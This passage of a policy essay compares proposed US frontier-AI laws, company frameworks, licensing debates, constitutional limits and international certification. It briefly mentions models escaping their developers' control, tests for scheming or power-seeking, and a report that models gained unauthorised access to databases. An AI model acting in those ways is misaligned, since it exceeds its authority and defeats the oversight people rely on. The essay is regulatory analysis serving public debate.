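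The main penalty an IVO faces is losing its licence. The bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so an IVO that was only careless would not have to compensate victims.

The bill would require every developer in its top tier, which covers only the largest companies, to retain an IVO and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the IVO would report at least every six months on the company's internal use of models as well as its releases. It would judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard would allow a very useful model to carry a considerable risk, and the bill doesn't explain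 how to compare, say, faster drug discovery with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic.

If the IVO finds a weakness, the company has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. The bill would fine a company up to $1 million a day for refusing access or misleading the department, but it lists no fine for leaving the weakness unfixed.

The bill also does not require the IVO to examine each new model before release. The developer must publish its own risk assessment before or at release, but the IVO might not look closely at the model until its next report. Two provisions reduce this gap. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment after a significant change in risk, and an IVO must file a supplementary report within seven days of deciding that a new ability has invalidated an earlier favourable finding. Still, a developer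 could lawfully release a model that no outsider had tested.

The power to block is in a separate part of the bill and covers every developer of a frontier model, including those too small to need an IVO. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must materially contribute to the incident in one of several ways, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

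The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this definition covers a risk that exists now or will soon arise, even if the catastrophe itself could be a year away, so the test is less demanding than the word "imminent" suggests. A court might read the definition more narrowly.

The order goes through several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts 45 days at most.
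2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary may then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may set it aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

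No court may review a provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional claims. The government could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days on its own authority. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

In exchange for this power, the bill limits the government's other options. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes these orders as the only way any federal actor may restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill explicitly includes the President. A company that had watched officials suspend Fable 5 without explanation would have good reason to want such a clause. But an administration could avoid it by giving a different reason for the restriction, such as export control.

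The July bill would also prevent states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The auditing clause covers any state rule on catastrophic risk that makes "approval" a condition of release, so under the bill California could not create such a licence of its own.

Trahan later dropped this preemption. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill as revised by 4 December keeps the IVOs and the power to block but leaves stronger state laws in force. The bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally joined the revision, although Trahan said the two were still talking.

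### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

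This brings the scheme close to a licence. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Sara Jacobs's office, Maloy says that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, which is the usual argument for making developers prove safety. The scheme still differs from a licence in its default, since a model that had met the standards would apparently not have to wait for approval.

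The draft also addresses dangers that a release licence would miss. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' abilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers, in effect, to ban fully automated AI research. Separately, the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. States could adopt stronger protections, since the sponsors describe the bill as a floor.

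Timing is the draft's main weakness. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could stop a dangerous model but would not have the embedded evaluators who might identify it. A shorter delay would help only if the government could find enough evaluators with the knowledge of frontier models to notice what the company's own engineers had missed.

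### The Senate talks

Three senators were close to proposing their own bill in July 2026, but disagreements with Anthropic held it up, sources told the news outlet Punchbowl. The senators were John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. Anthropic wanted to require developers to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relayed the story.

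The bill's terms became clearer in September. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. Part of the bill would override state laws on some of the same risks. Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) added that companies would have to demonstrate that they were taking reasonable precautions. Developers would therefore bear part of the burden of proof without having to wait for permission.

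The negotiators had not agreed on who would test the models, which was the main dispute according to Stan. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, went further, saying that meaningful legislation would send the most powerful models to the national laboratories, where scientists would assess whether they could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help build biological or nuclear weapons. These laboratories hold classified knowledge about weapons, so Cantwell's choice of tester seems the best of those proposed for weapons risks.

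On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The senators had published no text by mid-September, so the standard for blocking a model and the details of the court challenge remained open.

### The two companies' schemes

In June, Anthropic published a framework that listed requiring a regulator to sue as one of several optional checks on its power. The draft bill that the company later circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, made this check mandatory. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a model and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference"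 to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public.

The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. These thresholds match the FRONTIER Act's, but the list of causes is shorter. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) lists three: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and a model that evades its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight.

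Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine a laboratory and its models periodically. The laboratory could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The FRONTIER Act starts the 72 hours when the IVO reaches its conclusion. That is safer, because an evaluator who saw the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment couldn't wait until the end to report it.

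OpenAI's framework has the firmest testing duty, requiring CAISI to test the most capable models before release, but the weakest consequence, because CAISI can't block them. Khan regards liability for severe harms as the scheme's backstop and its hardest part to define. Liability might work well against a company with a great deal to lose, but it works less well for the largest harms, because a court can't collect more than the company has and a judgment comes after people have died.

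### One dangerous model under each scheme

Suppose a developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier finishes a model on 1 March and plans to offer it as a service on 1 April. The model can find unknown flaws in hospital software and write programs that exploit them, and such an attack could kill dozens of patients. The company has trained the model to refuse these requests and, based on its own tests, considers this safeguard good enough. An outsider with a week's access would find a way around it.

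Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the outcome depends on whether the IVO examines the model in March. If it concludes on 20 March that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary learns of this by 23 March. If the Secretary then serves a provisional order on 27 March, the company has until 6 April to request a hearing. If it waits until the last day, the Secretary has until 6 May to decide. The provisional order holds until 11 May at the latest, and a final order issued that day would last into August. But if the IVO spends March reviewing the company's governance instead, the model goes on sale alongside the company's own reassuring report, and the first warning of danger may come from a hospital. Trahan's revision would leave the federal government in much the same position, though a state with a stronger law could also act.

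Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the model before the company's own engineers could use it, so they might find the problem in the first days of March. But in the first 18 months after enactment, the Secretary would have to learn of the danger in some other way. The Senate bill would have given a similarly early warning if Cantwell had prevailed and the national laboratories had tested the model before release. But the choice of tester was not settled, so nobody can say how the bill would have worked.

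Suppose that under Anthropic's draft the evaluator completes a periodic assessment on 30 March. The report could reach the department on 2 April, a day after the release. Government lawyers would then have to persuade a judge to halt sales, and the judge would weigh the danger to patients against the losses to the company and its customers. Federal judges can grant temporary orders within days, sometimes within hours, but the model would stay on sale until one did.

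Under OpenAI's framework, CAISI would probably find the weakness before 1 April if it had the staff to test on time, and would recommend a stronger safeguard. The company could still release the model if it published the findings and its reply. Publication is partly meant to embarrass the company, and it would, but it might also alert attackers to the weak safeguard unless CAISI kept the details out of the published findings.

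If a licence were required, the company could not release the model until a regulator was satisfied, so an assessment that lasted until May would delay the company without endangering any patients. A licence would not protect patients if the assessor missed the weakness, because the model would then go on sale with the government's approval.

| Scheme | Who learns of the danger, and when | Who can stop the release | On what standard | Who must go to court |
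|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The IVO, perhaps only after release; then Commerce within 72 hours | The Secretary of Commerce | A present or impending catastrophic risk | The developer |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators, before internal use, once the duty begins | The Secretary of Commerce | Unacceptable danger, with safety standards set by government | Presumably the developer |
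| Senate talks, September | Undecided | The government | A model judged unsafe, with details undecided | The developer |
| Anthropic's draft | A registered evaluator; then Commerce within 72 hours of the completed assessment | A federal court | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The government |
| OpenAI's framework | CAISI, before release if it meets its deadline | Only the developer | None | Injured people, afterwards |
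| Licence for each release | The assessor and the regulator, before release | The regulator, by withholding approval | Whether the developer has shown that the model is safe | The developer |

In this example, the date of the outside test matters more than the strength of the power to block. The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary a much stronger power than Anthropic's draft does, yet neither would protect the hospitals if the evaluator arrived in April. A modest amendment to the FRONTIER Act could fix most of this by requiring an IVO to test each new model and the developer to then wait two weeks before release. The Secretary would have time to act, and a harmless model would be delayed only by the test and the two weeks. Supporters of a licence would still object that an inattentive Secretary could let the two weeks pass without acting.

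### Criticism of the weaker drafts, and the replies

Anthropic's draft angered many safety advocates. Nathan Calvin of the AI safety advocacy group Encode said he was "viscerally angry" about it. Calvin noted that the draft directs the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but does not mention the harm from failing to block it. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause was not written to do. Calvin concluded that getting an order against a frontier model would probably be harder under the draft than under existing law.

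Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price, because the draft lets them certify themselves and sets no standards for them. The ban on payments that depend on results wouldn't prevent this, because a company that dislikes one evaluator's report can hire another next year. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act also has some incentive to please its client, but it could lose its licence for approving weak protections.

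The draft's rigidity makes these faults harder to correct. It doesn't let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, and it overrides the state laws that might fill the gap, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser, of the AI auditing organisation AVERI, argued that a law which preempts many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve. In an earlier statement on Capitol Releases, Purser had called the July FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal to date, partly because its preemption was narrower.

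Anthropic defended the draft as a version of the framework it had promoted since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Even Hashim, who thinks the draft serves Anthropic's business interests, finds it better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

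The court requirement is easier to defend than Anthropic's critics allow. Officials had recently suspended one of the company's models without explaining why, and a judge would have made them produce evidence. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic on this point, saying it fears enforcement against itself more than it worries about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. He may be right, but a judge's involvement is still a reasonable safeguard if temporary orders are quick to obtain. It is much harder to justify telling a judge, who may never have worked on AI, to give no special weight to the views of the department and the evaluators, and to list only the disadvantages of stopping the model. Congress could keep the court requirement and drop the other two provisions.

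Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* to the July FRONTIER Act's preemption clause and to its lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Trahan's revision answers the first objection. On the second, the July text does let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident, such as stolen weights or a loss of control, and an employee could presumably use that channel. But an engineer who believes the company has hidden a bad test result from its IVO has no such channel. When release is lawful by default and no outsider has to test the model first, that engineer may be the only person who could warn the government before the model goes on sale.

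## The case against government approval of releases

Many opponents of approval accept that a frontier model could help someone build a weapon, but think that officials with control over releases would do more harm than the models they stopped. Others doubt that an agency could use this power competently, or that the US Constitution allows it. Most of their arguments are against requiring a licence for each release, though some also apply to a block order.

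### Political leverage

A company that has spent a billion dollars on a model earns little from it until release, so an official who can withhold permission can demand a great deal. In *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026), an analyst at the James Madison Institute, expects the first demands to be reasonable, such as proof that the model won't help build a cyberweapon. A later administration might ask the company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel cites China, where officials turned a duty to register algorithms into a power to refuse models on ideological grounds.

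Opponents can also point to the US government's 2026 order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology, which followed a dispute over mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Noble and McSherry (2026), of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argue in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* that the Pentagon wanted to punish an uncooperative company and had no legitimate security concern. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, finds few clear limits on the government's power to sanction AI companies.

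Political opposition may be a weak check. Masnick's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026) describes investors who accused President Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models, then cheered when the Trump administration did so in June.

Supporters of approval can reply that all this happened without a licensing statute. By the autumn of 2026 the administration had a framework for reviewing models but had not published it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for a copy (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*), and in October Conner still could not tell which models the framework covered (2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). Sexton proposes a statute to make the decisions predictable. That works only if the new procedure replaces the improvised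 ones, as the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause attempts to ensure. If Congress added a licence to the powers officials already use, they would have one more way to apply pressure.

### Market power and open weights

Much of the cost of approval is the same for a large company as for a small one. If tests, lawyers and extra staff cost $10 million per model, that is 1% of a $1 billion model budget but 20% of a $50 million one. *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, warns that licensing could leave a handful of rich companies with most of the market, and that the burden could impede useful safety research.

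Most proposals try to protect small developers by exempting them, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford lawyers. But the exemption doesn't help a company that is growing past the threshold. It would face the full cost all at once, and waiting for approval may hurt it more than the fees. A large company can keep selling its approved models while the regulator examines the next one, whereas a newcomer may have nothing else to sell. Congress could reduce the problem by paying for a company's first review and putting it at the front of the queue.

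Requiring approval could also end the publication of frontier models' weights in the country that adopts it. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and no regulator can recall it, so a cautious official might never find the evidence strong enough to approve one. Researchers outside the large companies would then lose the chance to study the most capable American models directly.

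Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, question whether restricting language models would achieve much. They discuss an exercise at MIT in which chatbots took an hour to suggest four possible pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them from synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia. They also ask which will multiply fastest: open models, laboratories able to make pathogens, or suppliers of the raw materials. If open models will, controlling the laboratories and suppliers may be more effective.

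The comparison with Wikipedia is out of date because it tested a chatbot from 2023. The argument about laboratories is stronger, but it applies far more to biology than to hacking. Somebody with instructions for a virus still needs equipment, materials and skill, each of which gives the authorities a chance to intervene, whereas a hacker with a capable model needs only a computer. A regulator could therefore have good reason to stop a company from publishing a model that excels at cyberattacks, even if Guha and colleagues are right about pathogens.

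### Delay and foreign rivals

The Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, called pre-approval a giant step backwards for innovation when reports of a White House review appeared in May 2026 (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, 2026). Delay can also make people less safe. A model that finds flaws in hospital software helps the hospital repair them, and each week of review delays those repairs by a week. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues in an article published by Encode that barriers to release lengthen the period in which companies have advanced models that the public and independent experts can't examine.

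Tiered release, which Third Way recommends, would address part of this. Anthropic first offered Mythos to selected organisations so that they could patch their systems, and a regulator could allow the same while it reviewed a model for general release. The law would have to allow this explicitly, because under a definition like the FRONTIER Act's, giving a model to even one hospital counts as deployment, and a licensing law that used that definition would keep the model from defenders too. Meeting Toner's objection would also require giving outside researchers access during the review. With both provisions, a review of 30 days, the longest that President Trump's order of 2 June requested, would do fairly little harm, but a year-long review would be hard to defend.

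Fear of losing to China has shaped American policy since Trump's first day back in office. According to Loesel, Trump rescinded Biden's order on sharing safety tests partly because it threatened the country's lead. Koonin, writing for the Hoover Institution, reports that Trump also withdrew a more ambitious draft of the June order to avoid hindering American leadership in AI. But Koonin also mentions senior economic advisers in the administration who wanted companies to demonstrate safety before release.

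A licence for release would limit what a rival could gain, because it delays sales but not research, and a company can train its next model while it waits. Foreign companies that sell in the United States would need the same licence, so a month's review would make every company's releases there a month later. But in other countries, an equally capable rival that didn't wait would reach customers a month earlier with each release, and American companies would have less revenue to spend on training. The loss would grow with the length of the review, and would be much larger if companies also needed permission to train.

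### Whether an agency could run the system

Guha and colleagues, lawyers and computer scientists based mainly at Stanford, argue that regulators often can't do what proposals to regulate AI would require. For licensing, disclosure, registration and auditing, they mainly ask whether engineers have agreed on methods for doing what the rule requires, and whether government has the staff, expertise and authority to enforce it. They don't consider whether Congress would pass the law.

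Licensing would be difficult to design and administer. A regulator would have to set standards for a general-purpose model without knowing how it would be used, and the same model may write poems for one customer and control machinery for another. The regulator would also have to supervise developers after granting the licence. According to the Stanford brief, establishing a new agency, eligibility criteria and test standards would take months, if not years.

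Guha and colleagues also warn that a rule may miss the harm that prompted it, as in their pathogen example, or be meant to secure safety, privacy, fairness and accuracy together, although more of one can mean less of another. They compare the alarm over AI with fears in 2010 that amateurs would use synthetic biology to engineer viruses at home. The predicted disasters didn't follow. The comparison is a fair warning against hasty laws, but one mistaken alarm is weak evidence that the alarm over AI is also mistaken.

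The difficulty of writing standards is the most serious of these problems, and *Certified Safe* admits it too. A narrow licence would reduce it, because an agency that checks only whether a model gives substantial help with weapons or major cyberattacks doesn't have to judge the model's poems or medical advice. The agency would still need good tests, but only for a few dangers.

The paper gives less support to people who want no regulation at all. Guha and colleagues find technical and institutional problems in all four approaches, including the two that opponents of licensing usually prefer, disclosure and auditing. The brief recommends reporting of harmful incidents and third-party audits with government oversight, so its position is close to that of the state laws.

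### Prior restraint of speech

A prior restraint stops people from expressing something until the government permits it. American courts presume that such restraints are unlawful. In 1971 the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under an influential opinion in the case, the government would have had to prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation.

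*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) nevertheless concludes that a carefully drafted approval law could be constitutional. Alex Mark wrote it as a fellow of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, with a mentor from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict limits on AI development. MIRI presents the analysis as a starting point because the subject is outside its team's expertise.

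Whether the First Amendment applies depends partly on which piece of a model the government restricts. Mark thinks courts would probably protect training algorithms as speech, because engineers write and discuss them. Weights are numbers that nobody reads, and Mark likens them to object code, the form of a program that only a machine uses. The text a model produces has a better claim to protection, because users mean something by it and readers learn from it.

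In *AI + 1A*, a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) takes a broader view of the right. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda. Barthold reasons that if people may receive foreign propaganda without asking the government, they may also receive a chatbot's answers. Barthold adds that a company's choices of training data and guardrails resemble an editor's.

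The Supreme Court hasn't decided the question. A federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide despite the argument that a chatbot's words were speech, and the parties later settled. Scholars also disagree about whose speech it would be. Salib describes one view that it belongs to the programmers and another that an AI could have rights of its own. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds the status of weights unclear and advises Congress to build free-speech protections into any licensing law anyway. That is sensible, because including the protections would be a much smaller burden than losing the law in court.

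Mark's comparison with object code relies on a case from the 1990s about Snuffle, an encryption program whose author, Daniel Bernstein, needed an export licence to publish it. As Mark stresses, the appeals court did not extend protection to object code. But it struck down the licensing rules as they applied to source code, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion. The court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never happened, so it is not binding, but it still suggests that licensing is more vulnerable to legal challenge than Mark allows.

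If a court treated a licence as a restraint on speech, Mark says, the law would need clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts and a rule that the government must justify a refusal. These requirements come largely from a 1965 case about film censorship. The last one undermines the main argument for a licence, that the developer should have to prove safety. The resulting system would be much like Anthropic's draft bill with a waiting period added. A regulator could still make the developer wait and hand over evidence, but to refuse permission it would have to show a judge that the model was dangerous.

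Mark suggests a way to avoid this. Courts are more lenient when a rule ignores the content of speech, as when a city requires a permit for any large event in a park. Tests of whether a model schemes or seeks power might count as rules about conduct. This argument suits an AI agent that breaks into computer networks, but not written instructions for making a pathogen, where the content itself is dangerous. Mark accepts that a court might say so.

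A court would then require the government to have a compelling reason for the restriction and to keep it narrow. Mark relies on a 2010 case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid legal training for terrorist groups without proof of an imminent attack. But *Holder* concerned people who worked with named organisations, whereas a company that releases a model offers it to the public. The decision also upheld a criminal law, not a system of advance permission. In a closer precedent from 1979, a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. A newspaper soon printed similar material and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on it.

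The government would have more trouble showing that its means are narrow, since refusing a licence suppresses millions of harmless answers along with the dangerous ones. For a hosted model, it could instead require a filter that blocks specific dangerous help. It could argue more convincingly that only refusal would work for open-weight models, because users can remove the filter.

The government's legal position would be weakest if it used a licence to change a model's values. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, argues that Anthropic expresses values when it trains Claude on written principles. On this view, *303 Creative v. Elenis*, the 2023 case of a web designer who didn't want to make wedding sites for same-sex couples, protects the company from having to build a model with different values. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, likewise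 sees a First Amendment obstacle to regulating what such principles contain. These arguments offer some protection against the political demands that Loesel fears, but only if a company is willing to sue the agency that will decide whether to approve its next model.

### Property, fair procedure and the powers of agencies

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Mark notes that the money a company has spent on a model might raise this issue but does not analyse it, which is a significant gap. Developers would probably lose such a claim. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed the government to ban the sale of eagle feathers without compensating existing owners, because they could still keep the feathers. A developer without a licence could likewise still use its model internally, unless the law also restricted that.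 A company that started training after the law passed would also struggle to argue that the restriction was unexpected. The claim would be stronger if the government demanded the weights and then used or disclosed them, because courts recognise trade secrets as property.

Due process requires the government to follow a fair procedure, usually with notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker, before it deprives somebody of property or liberty. On Mark's account, a company is entitled to this procedure only if it already has a right that the government would be taking away. An applicant that hopes for a licence has no such right, much as a lecturer on a one-year contract had no right to a second year in a 1972 case. A company that holds a licence should normally get a hearing before the agency revokes it. In an emergency the hearing can come afterwards, as it can when officials seize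 rotten food.

This is the most convincing part of Mark's analysis, with one qualification. If the regulator must by law approve any model that meets a fixed list of requirements, a developer whose model meets them can claim a right to the licence before receiving it. Congress can easily address this by giving applicants a hearing too. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders already look broadly compatible with these rules.

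The remaining objection is that agencies lack the legal authority to create an approval system. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to power-plant rules in 2022, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Mark concludes that no agency yet has the authority to license frontier models in general. Biden's order on safety tests relied on the Defense Production Act, but Mark considers the act a poor basis for controlling releases because it exists to secure supplies. This reasoning seems sound, but it supports passing a statute rather than rejecting approval. It also leaves open how far officials can go with narrower powers, such as the export controls they used against Anthropic's models in June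 2026.

Even an agency with clear authority would move slowly. By Mark's count, White House review of a draft rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and a second review 90 more. A separate law on government paperwork could add over 200 days whenever the agency wanted new information from companies. Mark therefore asks Congress to exempt the regulator from most of these steps. That would help it keep up with new models, but it would remove public comment, one of the ordinary protections against political abuse. Congress could compromise by letting urgent rules take effect at once but expire unless the agency then completed the full procedure.

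### What opponents would do instead

The alternatives range from no new rules to fairly demanding ones. Coleman (2026), in slides for a committee of Kentucky legislators, recommends relying on existing law on fraud, defamation, discrimination and consumer protection rather than creating special regimes for AI. Loesel prefers voluntary testing by CAISI, which has examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

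California, New York and Illinois have chosen to require transparency. Developers must publish a safety framework, which is reviewed every year, and report on each new model by the time it is released. The main differences below are drawn largely from a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
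| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeated violation | $3 million for a repeated violation |
| Regular filings on who owns the company | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yes |

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but later changes brought it closer to California's law. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* objects that even the original, stricter version let developers write their own safety protocols and decide which risks were reasonable. Under these laws, a company could publish a poor plan, follow it and release a dangerous model.

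Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 writes into law what the major companies already said they did. This keeps the burden low, as opponents of licensing want, but it also means the law may change little at the most careful companies. It has more effect on companies that would otherwise have dropped a promise or never made one.

Anyone who accepts the broadest free-speech argument against licensing will have trouble defending parts of the alternative. Liability is supposed to deter companies that would ignore the published plans, but Barthold cites a 1959 case in which the Supreme Court refused to hold a bookseller responsible for every book in the shop, because a frightened bookseller would stock fewer books. If a model's answers are speech, that reasoning also limits lawsuits over them. Disclosure requirements are open to challenge too. Coleman cites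 *NetChoice v. Bonta* and says that courts often reject compulsory disclosures that are subjective or too burdensome.

There is little evidence from practice, and most of it comes from California. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, while the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027, as The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act*. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) reviewed California's law in November, a year after it passed. They write that previously hypothetical risks became documented during that year, as models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases. They support the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but they still treat basic choices as open: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

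Singer and colleagues also say California must strengthen independent evaluation, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research. So far the law has produced a system for collecting information, and nobody has shown that it prevents accidents. Annual audits in Illinois should be a better test of whether companies follow their published plans, but they don't begin until 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

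## The case for authorising models internationally

An American licence would control which models companies could release in the United States. It wouldn't stop a company elsewhere from publishing a model's weights, or someone in a third country from downloading them to attack an American hospital. Advocates of international rules want to close this gap. Some propose inspecting national regulators, while others want a treaty that could pause the development of a dangerous model or forbid large training runs.

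### Why national approval might not be enough

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives several ways harm could cross borders. An online service reaches the whole world at once. A thief can copy a model and send it anywhere, and somebody could design a pathogen in one country and release it in another.

A country with a large market has some influence abroad, because foreign companies that want its customers have to follow its rules. The European Union's privacy law changed what Apple, Google and Microsoft did and influenced company policies and government rules in at least 120 countries. But a developer that gives its weights away and has no business in the United States loses nothing if American officials refuse it a licence.

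Developers could also move to a lenient country, train their models there and serve their customers over the internet. Moving thousands of engineers and several data centres would be expensive, so companies may threaten this more often than they do it. Even so, the threat could make a government relax its rules, particularly if that government already fears falling behind a rival. Trager and colleagues worry that governments would compete to be lenient, even though each might accept strict rules if the others did too.

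How much international authorisation matters depends on what the rule requires. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A halt that lasts decades therefore has to be international. A month's review before release would set a country back far less, and one country could reasonably adopt it alone.

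### Certifying regulators instead of models

Trager and colleagues would leave the approval of models to national regulators and create an International AI Organization to check the regulators. The system would work as follows:

1. Governments, companies and outside experts agree on minimum safety standards.
2. Each member state writes the standards into its own law and appoints a regulator.
3. The organisation audits the state and certifies it if its laws and its enforcement are good enough.
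4. Certified states refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

The standards could require each state to issue three kinds of licence. The first would cover developing and deploying any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The second would cover companies that train large models. The third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 suitable chips, which would have to turn away unlicensed companies and report large training runs.

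A Canadian developer, for example, would apply to a Canadian regulator, and the international organisation would check whether that regulator was doing its job. A state that couldn't afford its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but the state would still have to punish them itself.

The obvious way for a government to cheat is to pass a strict law and not enforce it. To catch this, the auditors could copy the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering and assesses states on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws. The auditors could also compare a government's account of its AI industry with the data centres' reports.

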